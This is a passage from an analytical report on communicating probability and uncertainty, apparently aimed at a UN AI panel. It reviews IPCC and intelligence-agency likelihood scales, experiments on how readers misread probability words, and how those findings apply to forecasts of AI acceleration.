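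Respondents also had trouble with the likelihood ranges. Kause and colleagues asked them which numerical range best represented each combination of likelihood and confidence, and counted an answer as accurate if it fell inside the official range.

| Wording shown to IPCC authors | Answers inside the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
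| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

These were the people who write the reports, so publishing a scale evidently doesn't ensure that even its users remember it. Kause and colleagues themselves mistakenly give 66–100% as the range for "very likely" at one point. The wider public also has difficulty with these terms, but that is a separate problem.

Both *Uncertainty* and Kause and colleagues draw on Janzwood's 2020 study of three IPCC special reports. In the summaries for policymakers, confidence terms made up 79% of the calibrated terms for the report on 1.5 °C of warming, 94% for the one on land, and 98.5% for the one on the oceans and frozen regions. The IPCC authors Janzwood interviewed said this was partly because their subjects had fewer numerical models than physical climate science does.

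Some of Janzwood's interviewees had added uncertainty terms only after writing most of the text. One said that a team with numerical glacier projections had reported "medium confidence" instead of a likelihood because the models were simple, but that the team hadn't done so consistently. Janzwood interviewed only 14 people, and just two had worked on a Working Group I report, so the study provides little evidence about the authors who use likelihood terms most.

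Governments also influence the wording because they approve the summaries line by line. *Uncertainty* recounts that at the 2021 meeting on Working Group I's contribution to the Sixth Assessment, Saudi Arabia's delegates objected to the word "unequivocally" and argued that "dominant" was not calibrated language. German delegates wanted stronger wording and asked why the authors had called it "virtually certain" that land would continue to warm more than the ocean, instead of stating it as a fact. The authors replied that natural variability could temporarily mask the warming. Calibrated terms gave both sides specific wording to dispute, but *Uncertainty* portrays the Saudi interventions as a way of slowing the proceedings. The UN's AI panel doesn't need governments to approve its findings, so it could adopt a scale without negotiating each term with them.

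Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* that confidence statements often rest on expert judgment without a transparent process that others could repeat. Mastrandrea, who led the 2010 note, is a co-author. To make the ratings depend less on the individual author, the team proposes basing confidence on systematic reviews, in which researchers search for and appraise studies by explicit rules. Their framework covers quantitative studies of policies that governments have already carried out. It would be harder to apply to a forecast about AI because there may be only a handful of studies to review.

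### Do confidence and likelihood count the same doubt twice?

Critics object that the two scales overlap. Suppose climate models give a 5% chance of an ocean current collapsing, but experts think there is a one-in-five chance that the models are badly wrong. In that case, they would put the chance of collapse at 40%. Their overall probability is then 12%, which is four fifths of 5% plus one fifth of 40%.

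They now have two ways to report the finding. They can give the models' result, "very unlikely", and use "medium confidence" to convey their doubts about the models. A reader who ignores the confidence level will then underestimate the risk. They can instead include those doubts in the probability and write "unlikely", because 12% is above the 10% limit for "very unlikely". If they also print "medium confidence", a reader may adjust the probability again for doubts it already includes.

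*Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) argues that the likelihoods in IPCC reports are neither uniformly the frequencies of classical statistics nor uniformly experts' degrees of belief. IPCC authors also disagree about how confidence relates to likelihood. According to Kause and colleagues' summary of Janzwood's interviews, some authors considered the two interchangeable, while others treated confidence as a separate judgment about the quality of the likelihood estimate. In the survey, respondents gave wider probability ranges when a likelihood term came with medium confidence, and the ends of those ranges moved towards 50%. Many authors therefore let confidence alter the probability, contrary to the IPCC's guidance.

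Defenders of two scales reply that decision-makers need to know how strong the evidence behind a probability is, as well as the probability itself. One panel might arrive at 12% from a long record of similar events, and another by averaging guesses. The second panel's figure is more likely to change when new evidence arrives, which may be a reason to fund research or choose reversible measures. The 2010 rule also limits the overlap between the scales, because authors who state a likelihood only when confidence is high have few remaining doubts to count twice. This second argument does not apply when authors publish a likelihood with medium confidence, as they did for the 1.5 °C finding.

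Bradley, Helgeson and Hill have proposed tying the two scales together by attaching confidence to the width of the probability range, so that authors can be more confident in a wider range. In the ocean example, the authors might have medium confidence that the chance of collapse is below 10% and high confidence that it is below 40%. A planner who needs a robust sea wall could use the second range. Mach and colleagues would replace the confidence scale with five levels of scientific understanding. Janzwood preferred to keep both scales but state what each is for, using likelihood for the result of a particular model or statistical analysis and confidence for the authors' own verdict.

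Janzwood's solution suits climate science better than AI. No established model produces a probability of AI acceleration, so a panel's probability would come almost entirely from its members' judgment. The members would need to agree beforehand that each member's probability should already reflect all their doubts about the evidence. The panel could then describe the evidence separately and tell readers not to adjust the probability for it.

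### What the grid would make of evidence on AI acceleration

Different claims about acceleration get different ratings. The steeper rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index is a measurement, so it needs no confidence term. The broader claim that AI capabilities are improving faster than before rests on a few consistent measures. A panel could reasonably call that medium evidence, though doubts about how well benchmarks represent wider abilities would count against a higher rating.

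Evidence that AI is causing the acceleration is weaker. It rests largely on METR's guess about one company, whose own staff disagreed, so "limited evidence, low agreement" seems the fair rating. Under the 2010 rules, a panel could report only that rating. Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors to rate a cause separately from the effects that depend on it. A panel could therefore rate the evidence for the faster pace higher than the evidence for any explanation of it, but it should not apply the higher rating to a forecast that assumes AI will keep speeding up its own development.

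The grid was not built for evidence that companies hold. Because of Anthropic's redactions, a panel that relies on METR's conclusion can't write a full traceable account. If some panel members saw the data confidentially, they might rate the evidence more highly, but readers would have to trust their rating. The panel also shouldn't count METR's assessment and Anthropic's own figures as independent lines of evidence, since both depend on the company's data. METR published its assessment in November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to test it.

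The most direct evidence on the forecast that six years of progress will fit into two is METR's small pilot study, and experts disagree about which trajectory AI will follow. A panel that applied the grid strictly would again report limited evidence and low agreement, and would assign no likelihood. That would accurately describe the state of the research, but it would give a finance ministry no better idea of the odds than the word "plausible" did.

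The 2010 guidance offers some grounds for going further. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report on improbable outcomes with severe consequences, using numbers where possible, and the 1.5 °C finding is a precedent for publishing a probability without high confidence. If the panel's members reached figures close to those in the pilot study, they could call the compression "unlikely (0–33%)" and add "limited evidence, low agreement". They would have to print those ratings every time, because readers who know the IPCC's convention would otherwise assume that "unlikely" implied high confidence.

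## How readers misread probability words

When a panel writes "unlikely", a minister reading it needs to understand roughly what probability the panel meant. Psychologists have tested how well readers do this, mostly with sentences from IPCC reports. They show people a sentence containing a word such as "unlikely" and ask what probability its authors had in mind. The answers tend to be closer to 50% than the authors intended, a pattern known as regressive reading.

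### Three studies of IPCC sentences

For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) recruited 223 volunteers aged 18 to 71, 60% of them students, through an electronic newsletter at the University of Illinois. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of which the researchers had altered, and moved a slider to the probability they thought the report's authors meant. They also gave the lowest and highest values that seemed to fit what the authors meant. Twelve of the sentences used "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" or "very unlikely", three for each term.

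The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups. One saw only the words, like a reader who doesn't know that the IPCC has a scale. Another could open the IPCC's table at any time. The other two saw the dual format, in which a numerical range follows the word in the sentence itself. One of these groups saw the IPCC's own ranges, and the other saw narrower ranges, 5 or 10 percentage points wide.

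| Term | Official range | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading in the dual format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

The median for "very likely" was only slightly too low, but a quarter of the volunteers who saw no numbers in the sentence put it below 70%. The error was much larger for "very unlikely", whose median was more than three times the official limit and the same as the median for "unlikely".

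This matters for a panel describing the chance of six years of AI progress happening in two. The 8% and 20% figures from METR's pilot study would be described as "very unlikely" and "unlikely", but readers who interpreted these terms as the volunteers did would typically take both to mean 33%. If the sentence also included the numerical range for each term, the typical readings would be 17% and 24%, which are still too high but in the right order.

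Access to the IPCC's table helped only a little. Budescu and colleagues found that 3% of volunteers without the table and 6% of those with it gave lowest and highest values for "very likely" that both fell inside the official range. The dual format helped more, cutting the share of best estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%, and the share of volunteers who put some of the terms in the wrong order from 64% to 50%. Volunteers who saw the narrower ranges also gave narrower answers, so they were paying some attention to the numbers.

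The team repeated the experiment in 2012 with a nationally representative sample of Americans, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). The article gives average readings of 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely", but does not tie them to a particular study. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, credit both the 2012 study and its successor with showing that the dual format makes readings less vague and closer to the official scale.

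The largest study appeared in 2014. It had 25 samples from 24 countries, and participants read the sentences in 17 languages. The project's grant report, which Grantome reproduces, gives a total of 10,792 valid responses. Each participant read eight IPCC sentences, either with the IPCC's table to consult or in the dual format. The lead author, Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, later summarised the share of answers inside the official ranges:

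| Term | With the IPCC's table | In the dual format |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Average of the four | 27% | 40% |

In their news report on the study, Verma, Howgego and Padma wrote that 27% of people understood the IPCC's meaning without the numbers and 40% with them. Those figures match the averages in the last row, so they are percentages of answers, not of people, since the same person could read "likely" correctly and "very likely" wrongly. Fordham University, where Budescu worked, reported that the vast majority of participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

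The dual format, which gives the numerical range beside the term, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", roughly doubled the share of correct answers for the two extreme terms. Even so, about two thirds of participants' answers for "very unlikely" fell outside the range. They had the definition in front of them, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

### Why readings drift towards 50%

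Readers misread the IPCC's probability words partly because its definitions don't match ordinary English. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, used answers from more than 300 Americans in the multinational survey, who had said what the four words meant to them outside any sentence. For each word, the researchers found the range of probabilities that it fitted better than the other three did. "Very unlikely" covered 0–15%, "unlikely" 15–40%, "likely" 40–75% and "very likely" 75–100%. An American who takes "very likely" to mean 80% is therefore reading it normally, but is wrong on the IPCC's scale.

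Ho and colleagues then checked these everyday ranges against the answers that British and Australian participants had given for the IPCC sentences. The everyday ranges contained 50% of the British answers and 45% of the Australian ones, compared with 27% and 25% for the IPCC's ranges. At least half the answers in each group still fell outside the everyday ranges, so people also differ a great deal from one another in how they interpret these words.

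Official scales differ too. The US National Intelligence Council defined "unlikely" as 20–45%, while Britain's Defence Intelligence used 15–20%. An official who reads both intelligence assessments and climate reports may see the same word used with two meanings.

A wide spread of answers can by itself make the average look regressive. Suppose eight readers in ten take "very unlikely" to mean 8%, and the other two miss the "un" and answer 92%. The average is about 25%, although nobody gave an answer near that. Some of Budescu's volunteers may have made mistakes of this kind. In *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* (Shaping Tomorrow's World), one of his collaborators describes a second analysis of the 2009 data. Readings of "very unlikely" varied more than readings of "very likely", and their average was closer to 50%. In three of the four groups, about a quarter of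 the volunteers put the highest possible value for "very unlikely" above 80%.

The test sentences may have contributed to the misreadings. To get enough examples of the low terms, Budescu and colleagues had rewritten four sentences, and three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" ended up as double negatives, such as "very unlikely" *not* to become more frequent, in a sentence about heatwaves. The collaborator found double negatives more confusing than any other combination, although the original team had seen no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. A panel can still avoid double negatives in its own assessments.

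Readers' prior beliefs may also affect their answers. Budescu told Verma and colleagues that the team had taken care to stress that it wasn't asking for opinions, but that some participants may have been unable to suppress theirs. Someone sure that heatwaves are becoming more frequent may read "likely" as 90%, while a sceptic may read it as 50%. Ho and colleagues recount that the 2012 study found that interpretations varied with readers' ideology, political affiliation and attitudes to the environment.

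Other studies found little sign that prior beliefs affect how readers interpret probability words. In 2009 Budescu and colleagues compared volunteers' interpretations with their views on climate change and found no consistent pattern. Juanchich and colleagues asked 196 American online workers and 198 British psychology students to interpret low and medium probability terms in IPCC sentences. Neither belief in climate change nor distrust of the science predicted the probabilities they gave. Prior beliefs probably influence some readers, but they don't seem to explain most of the misreading.

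That last experiment also gives reason to doubt that the 27% from the multinational study is a fixed rate. Its participants could click a button to see the IPCC's definitions, as some volunteers could in 2009. Among the Americans, 65% of readings of "very unlikely" fell inside the official range, as did 44% among the British students, compared with only 16% in the multinational study. Differences in the samples and sentences may explain the gap, but readers can evidently do much better under some conditions than others.

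Readers can take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it describes something very bad than when it describes something neutral, according to earlier experiments cited in *Lost in translation?* (Harris, Corner and colleagues, 2013). One possible reason is that underestimating a serious danger usually does more harm than overestimating it, so people err on the safe side. Readers' interpretations also depend on how common the event is. Juanchich and colleagues give the example of rain that a forecaster calls "unlikely", which might justify an umbrella in London but not in Madrid.

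Readers have no familiar frequency for a large AI acceleration, and they disagree about whether it would be bad. An official who expects it to bring mass unemployment or a loss of control might read "unlikely" as 35%, while one who mainly expects new medicines might read it as 20%. This extrapolates from research on other subjects, but it suggests that a panel should not assume that officials in a labour ministry and a science ministry will read a probability word the same way.

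### "Unlikely" and "a small possibility"

Two phrases can convey the same probability but draw readers' attention to different outcomes. "There is a small possibility of a flood" draws attention to the flood happening, while "a flood is unlikely" draws attention to it not happening. Psychologists call this property directionality, and they can detect it by asking people to finish a sentence with a reason.

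*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one, 481 UK residents completed a flood forecast by choosing between two reasons, that the area was close to the river or far from it. When the forecast described a flood as "unlikely", 97% chose the reason against a flood, but only 20% did when it described "a small possibility" of one. Yet the participants attached similar numbers to the two phrases, 24% to "unlikely" and 19% to "a small possibility".

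The same participants looked at a chart of projected sea-level rise and picked a value to complete a sentence. Of those whose sentence used "unlikely", 60% picked a value that none of the models had produced, compared with 11% of those whose sentence used "a small possibility". Readers could misread a panel in the same way if it called a large AI acceleration "unlikely" without stating its size. Some might imagine an overnight leap to superintelligence and dismiss the warning, when the panel meant six years of progress in two years.

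Many participants also took "unlikely" as a sign of disagreement. They imagined a televised discussion in which a scientist commented on a possible rise in temperature. When the scientist called the rise "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the other speakers, compared with 22% when the scientist called it "a small possibility". This may be because people often use "unlikely" to contradict someone in everyday conversation.

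Another experiment, with 802 people, attributed the forecast to the IPCC and added a purely numerical version. Participants estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with the forecast, and reported whether it drew their attention to warming reaching 3 °C or not reaching it.

| Wording of the forecast | Scientists thought to agree | Participants who focused on warming reaching 3 °C |
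|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to reach 3 °C | 42 in 100 | 34% |
| A small probability of reaching 3 °C | 59 in 100 | 75% |
| A 10–33% probability of reaching 3 °C | 62 in 100 | 79% |
| Likely not to reach 3 °C | 40 in 100 | 39% |

The number had much the same effect as the positive phrase. Rewording the sentence to say what was likely not to happen brought no improvement over "unlikely". The experiment did not include a dual format such as "unlikely (10–33%)", so it can't show whether adding the number would offset the effect of the word.

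Attention may matter less than these differences suggest if it doesn't change what people feel or do. Participants reported about the same level of concern whichever forecast they read. In a further experiment with 873 people, however, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely". The wording clearly affected perceived agreement when the forecast temperature was lower than people expected, but the effect disappeared when the forecast was more extreme than they expected. A threefold acceleration of AI is probably more extreme than many officials expect, so the wording might have little effect on how much agreement they see behind the forecast.

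In their 2020 paper, Juanchich and colleagues asked 55 people to play a landslide expert who read a forecast and decided whether to evacuate an area. Each participant made 48 decisions. Half the forecasts used the IPCC's terms, such as "unlikely", and half used positive equivalents, such as "a small probability". The participants attached similar probabilities to both sets but evacuated more often when they read the positive phrases. With the positive phrases, they failed to evacuate before a landslide in 6% of decisions and evacuated needlessly in 31%. With the IPCC's terms, the figures were 11% and 17%.

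Whether the extra caution was worthwhile depended on the rules of the game. Participants gained 20 points for a correct evacuation and lost 5 for a needless one, but lost 50 if they stayed and a landslide struck. Evacuation was therefore the better choice whenever the chance of a landslide was above about 7%. The researchers also set the frequency of landslides at the top of each official range, so an "unlikely" one struck 33% of the time. As a result, participants scored more points with the positive phrases even though they made more wrong decisions. In the game, the penalty for a needless evacuation was a tenth of the penalty for staying through a landslide. For a government, the loss from preparing for an AI acceleration that never comes could be a much larger fraction of the loss from being caught unprepared. In that case, a phrase that encourages more preparation would not necessarily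 lead to better decisions.

These findings partly conflict with regressive reading. Readers put too high a number on "very unlikely", which should make them too cautious, but the phrase also makes them think about the event not happening, which should make them less cautious. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. In the landslide game, people understood the probabilities in much the same way and still acted differently. A minister might say, if asked, that a panel's "very unlikely" meant a 30% chance of a large AI acceleration, and still leave it out of the budget because they can think only of reasons it won't happen.

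The tension is weaker for "unlikely" than for "very unlikely". In the 2025 experiments, readers' average interpretations of "unlikely" were 19% and 24%, well inside the official range. If a panel believes the chance is 20% and writes "unlikely", readers may get the number about right, and directionality would then be the bigger problem.

### Translation and summaries

Harris and colleagues studied how people interpret the IPCC's probability terms in Chinese. They first compared 110 psychology students in London with 84 in Jinan, China. The students saw the terms from the IPCC's 2007 assessment one at a time, without a surrounding sentence, and gave a probability for each.

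The official Chinese version translated "unlikely" with a phrase that literally means "impossible", and about half the Chinese students gave it a probability of zero. Many Chinese readers could therefore have concluded that an event would not happen when the IPCC meant that it had a chance of up to 33%. The researchers substituted a better translation for the rest of their analysis, but other problems remained. The Chinese students' median estimates were 70% for "very likely" and 50% for "likely". Only 6% of them put all seven terms in the intended order, compared with 37% of the British students.

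For a second study, the researchers approached 80 people in London's Hyde Park and 105 in a park in Jinan. The Chinese medians for "likely" and "very likely" were again 50% and 70%. "Very unlikely" was an exception, since more Chinese than British readers gave an answer inside the official range. One British participant, thinking aloud, planned to give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive. Across the two studies, British answers were on average 26 percentage points away from 50%, and Chinese answers were 16.

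The participants came from only one city in each country, so they can't represent the two countries, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of translation from that of culture. Chinese may also have fewer settled expressions for probability. In earlier research that Harris and colleagues cite, Chinese speakers used the IPCC's Chinese translation of "likely" to mean anything from 20% to 95%. But participants in both countries gave regressive answers even when there was no climate statement, so regressive reading doesn't depend on beliefs about the climate.

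Numbers don't have to be translated in this way. Budescu reports that in the 2014 study, the dual format brought readings in different languages closer together. This benefit could matter more to the UN's AI panel than to a national body, because the panel advises a forum open to all countries. If "unlikely (0–33%)" were mistranslated into Chinese as "impossible (0–33%)", the word would also contradict the range, and an attentive translator or reader might notice.

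Summaries can cause similar trouble. If an official asks a chatbot to summarise a report, and the summary keeps "unlikely" but drops the range, the official has only the word to go on. A summary that replaces "unlikely" with "a small chance" may keep roughly the same probability but shift the reader's attention from why the event might not happen to why it might. One that uses "improbable" may introduce a word that the panel never defined. A range beside the word is probably more likely to be kept in a summary than one in an appendix table, since anyone who quotes the sentence will quote the range too.

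### Officials, single sentences and prior knowledge

The IPCC writes for governments, but almost all these experiments tested students, online workers or members of the public. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft an IPCC summary for policymakers, in effect made this criticism of the 2014 study. He told Verma and colleagues that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and that none had "raised any serious objection". But the lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood the terms, because people who misread a word usually don't know that they have.

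The little evidence from professionals suggests that expertise doesn't remove the problem. Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian and 27 British intelligence analysts how well various probabilities fitted each of a set of terms. The best fit for "unlikely" averaged 31% among the Canadians and 28% among the British, but individuals varied widely. Only 56% of the British analysts' judgments agreed with the scale used by Britain's Defence Intelligence. The IPCC authors whom Kause and colleagues surveyed also often gave answers outside the official ranges, though the confidence levels in those questions may have influenced their answers. Both samples of analysts were small, and neither consisted of the ministers and senior officials who act on assessments. Juanchich and colleagues say that researchers still need to test policymakers.

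Unlike survey participants, officials can ask an author what a probability phrase means. The chairman of the Policy Planning Staff learned what "serious possibility" meant by asking Kent. But he and his staff had already formed their own impression by then, and most of a report's readers cannot ask its author.

Participants in the experiments also read the sentences outside the reports they came from. A full chapter would explain the evidence, which might help a reader judge whether "very unlikely" meant 1% or 9%. But participants read only a handful of sentences, knew that the researchers were interested in the probability words, and in some groups could open the definitions with one click. Someone halfway through a report of several hundred pages has to remember a table from the beginning, so the experiments may underestimate how often such readers forget the definitions. An official who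 receives a single sentence in a briefing is much like the participants who saw only the words.

Some apparent misreadings may be reasonable. Suppose an official thinks there is a 40% chance of six years of AI progress in two, and then reads that a panel considers it "very unlikely (0–10%)". If the official trusts the panel as much as their own judgment and assumes the panel means about 8%, a sensible new estimate is 24%, the average of the two. This is a normal way to learn from an expert about AI, but 24% is the wrong answer to the question of what the panel meant.

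Budescu and colleagues asked participants what the authors intended, so an answer of 24% would count as an error in their studies. But if participants sometimes gave their own opinion instead, as Budescu suspected, some of the answers outside the official ranges reflect disagreement or caution, and readers understand the terms better than the 27% and 40% figures indicate. This could also help explain why so many answers stayed outside the range even when the sentence included it. It can't explain the regressive answers to words shown without a sentence, because participants had no event to form an opinion about.

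A panel needs to know whether officials misunderstand "very unlikely" or understand it and believe the chance is higher. Clearer wording can help with a misunderstanding, but if officials disagree, the panel needs to give them better evidence or reconsider its own estimate. Researchers could tell the two apart by asking each reader what probability the authors meant and what probability the reader would give.

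## Choosing words, numbers or both

A panel can express the same judgment in several ways. It can write "unlikely" and define the word in a table elsewhere, or put the table's range in the sentence, as in "unlikely (0–33%)". It can also give a narrower range, such as "unlikely (15–25%)", or drop the word and write "a 20% chance". The more precise formats give readers more information but commit the panel to a more specific claim.

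### The same odds on three scales

Intelligence agencies faced this choice before AI panels did. *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reports that agencies adopted policies for communicating probability after the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 war in Iraq, and that virtually all chose fixed lists of words with numerical ranges. The US list is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence known as ICD 203. The British list, the Probability Yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

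| US term | Range | UK term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0, up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
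| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Unlike the IPCC's ranges, the US and UK ranges don't nest inside one another. The US ranges share endpoints, so 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The UK ranges have gaps between them, so some probabilities, including 50%, have no term. Both problems affect the figures on AI acceleration from METR's pilot study, because the experts' 20% has two US terms and the superforecasters' 8% has no UK term.

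| Scale | 20% | 8% |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| US | On the line between very unlikely and unlikely | Very unlikely |
| UK | Highly unlikely, at the top of the range | In the gap between remote chance and highly unlikely |

A British analyst who estimated 8% would presumably round it to 10% and write "highly unlikely". That term also covers 20%, so readers couldn't tell the two estimates apart, although one is two and a half times the other. An American analyst could call both "very unlikely". An official who read "highly unlikely" in a British assessment and "unlikely" in one that used the IPCC's scale might think the estimates differed, even if both were 20%.

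Fixed ranges also distort changes over time. If a panel using the US scale raised its estimate from 19% to 21%, the word would change, but if it then raised the estimate to 44%, the word would stay the same. ODNI tells analysts to explain how each major judgment differs from earlier ones, but this helps only if they also report changes within a range. The distortion matters more for AI than for most subjects because a panel may have to revise its estimate several times a year.

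The American and British standards also treat confidence differently from the IPCC. ODNI forbids analysts to state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, which the IPCC did in its finding on the Atlantic currents. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based partly on how quickly the situation is changing. They can therefore publish a probability with low confidence, whereas IPCC authors normally need high confidence before giving one.

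### How much accuracy rounding loses

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and Kennedy thought they meant the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts the episode and tests a common defence of such wording, that political forecasts are too uncertain for finer distinctions to mean anything.

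The researchers used 888,328 forecasts made by 1,832 people in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions covered events such as elections and nuclear tests, and participants answered in percentages. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its verbal category and calculated how much worse the scores became.

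| Categories used for rounding | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven US terms | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two, like "we judge" and its opposite | 31.4% | 562.0% |

Using the US terms reduced accuracy only slightly, even for superforecasters. Their losses on the coarser scales look very large partly because their scores started so close to zero. The seven US terms did better than seven equal ranges because the US ranges are narrow near 0 and 100%, where superforecasters had the most accuracy to lose. A panel that uses a good seven-term scale therefore loses little accuracy on average, but one that reports only high, medium or low confidence could lose much more if readers treat those levels as probabilities.

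An average can hide how much accuracy a single estimate loses when it falls on the boundary between two terms. On the US scale, a reader who takes midpoints will read a 20% estimate as 12.5% if the analyst writes "very unlikely" and as 32.5% if the analyst writes "unlikely". If events of this kind happen 20% of the time, the first reading worsens the expected Brier score by about 3.5% and the second by about 10%. A ministry that multiplied the probability by the expected damage would get a figure 2.6 times as high from "unlikely" as from "very unlikely".

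The study's results don't justify a figure as precise as 21%. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, which would be roughly nine percentage points apart if evenly spaced. Nearly three quarters of all forecasts were multiples of 5%. For forecasters in general, rounding estimates below about 14% or above 86% made the average score worse but slightly improved the median, so there is less reason to trust an exact 8% from people without a forecasting record than from superforecasters.

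The biggest limitation is that participants made their forecasts, on average, only 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for the shorter and longer horizons in their data, but acknowledged that they could not test forecasts several years ahead. We still don't know whether anyone can usefully distinguish a 15% chance from a 25% chance of an AI acceleration by the end of 2028.

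### What readers take from each format

A precise judgment is useful only if readers understand it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people, mostly from Australia and other English-speaking countries, eight statements from US intelligence reports. A control group saw only the words. Of the other participants, some could click to open the US table, some could hover over the word to see its range, and some saw the range in brackets. Participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought was intended, and the researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one.

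| Format | Overlap with the official range | Overlap as recalculated in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% |
| Table behind a link | 39% | 60% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 60% |
| Range in the sentence | 66% | 82% |

The last column comes from Mandel and Irwin (2021), *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*. They objected that the original measure penalised people for being precise. Under it, someone who read "likely" as 60–75% scored 60%, although that range lies inside the official 55–80%. All the scores were higher on their measure, but putting the range in the sentence still scored well above the alternatives.

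Convenience explains only part of the difference. Of the people who had the link, 47% opened the table, and those who did looked at it for about two of the eight statements. Even they reached only 44% overlap on the original measure. In the group that saw the range in the sentence, 82% of best estimates fell within the official range, compared with 40% in the multinational study of IPCC sentences. Wintle and colleagues thought the IPCC's overlapping ranges might explain some of that gap. Their volunteers may also have been unusually attentive, since they had signed up in advance to hear about a research project.

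Small details of format also matter. Wintle and colleagues cite work by Harris and others in which readers gave less regressive answers when they saw both ends of a range, such as "0–33%", than when they saw "< 33%". The order of word and number also has an effect. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely [20% chance]" and "20% chance [unlikely]". When the word came alone or first, people more often thought of outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of the possible range. When the number came first, their answers were spread fairly evenly around the correct one.

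A panel could drop the word if the number conveys most of the meaning. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found that numbers, with or without words, conveyed the intended probability better than words alone. They noted in the preprint that the combination had no advantage over numbers alone. The remaining argument for keeping the word is that some readers prefer words and will supply their own if the panel doesn't.

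Budescu proposed in 2016 that the IPCC keep its seven standard terms but redefine them to fit ordinary usage, with ranges that don't overlap. The IPCC would print a range every time it used a term, and authors could narrow that range when the evidence allowed. If "likely" normally meant 60–85%, for example, they could write "likely (65–75%)". The change would make new IPCC reports somewhat harder to compare with earlier ones, but an AI panel has no earlier scale to preserve.

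The option to narrow the range would be especially useful in assessments of AI acceleration, because "unlikely (15–25%)" excludes most of the probabilities that "unlikely (0–33%)" allows. The panel would have to explain what the narrower range means, since readers could interpret it as the spread of members' opinions or the imprecision of a shared estimate.

Wintle and colleagues point out that a scale fitted to ordinary usage may have no word for very small probabilities, because it is built from averages of many people's interpretations, which drift towards 50%. A panel concerned with catastrophic outcomes needs to distinguish 5% from 0.5%, and may have to use numbers to do so, whatever scale it adopts.

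### Whether numbers lower trust

Experts sometimes worry that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Some participants read only a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a numerical range, or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

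Across the experiments, the range lowered trust in the statistic by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence lowered trust in the statistic by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. The researchers then ran a trial on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers rated an article about unemployment. A range of 3.7–4.1% around the figure of 3.9% had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

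The result has held up fairly well. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using a statistic about Covid-19. Giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and did not significantly affect trust in its source. In a second study, 2,309 people in the UK read about current or projected deaths from the disease. Participants trusted a projection of 591 deaths a day no less when it included a range of 371 to 1,081.

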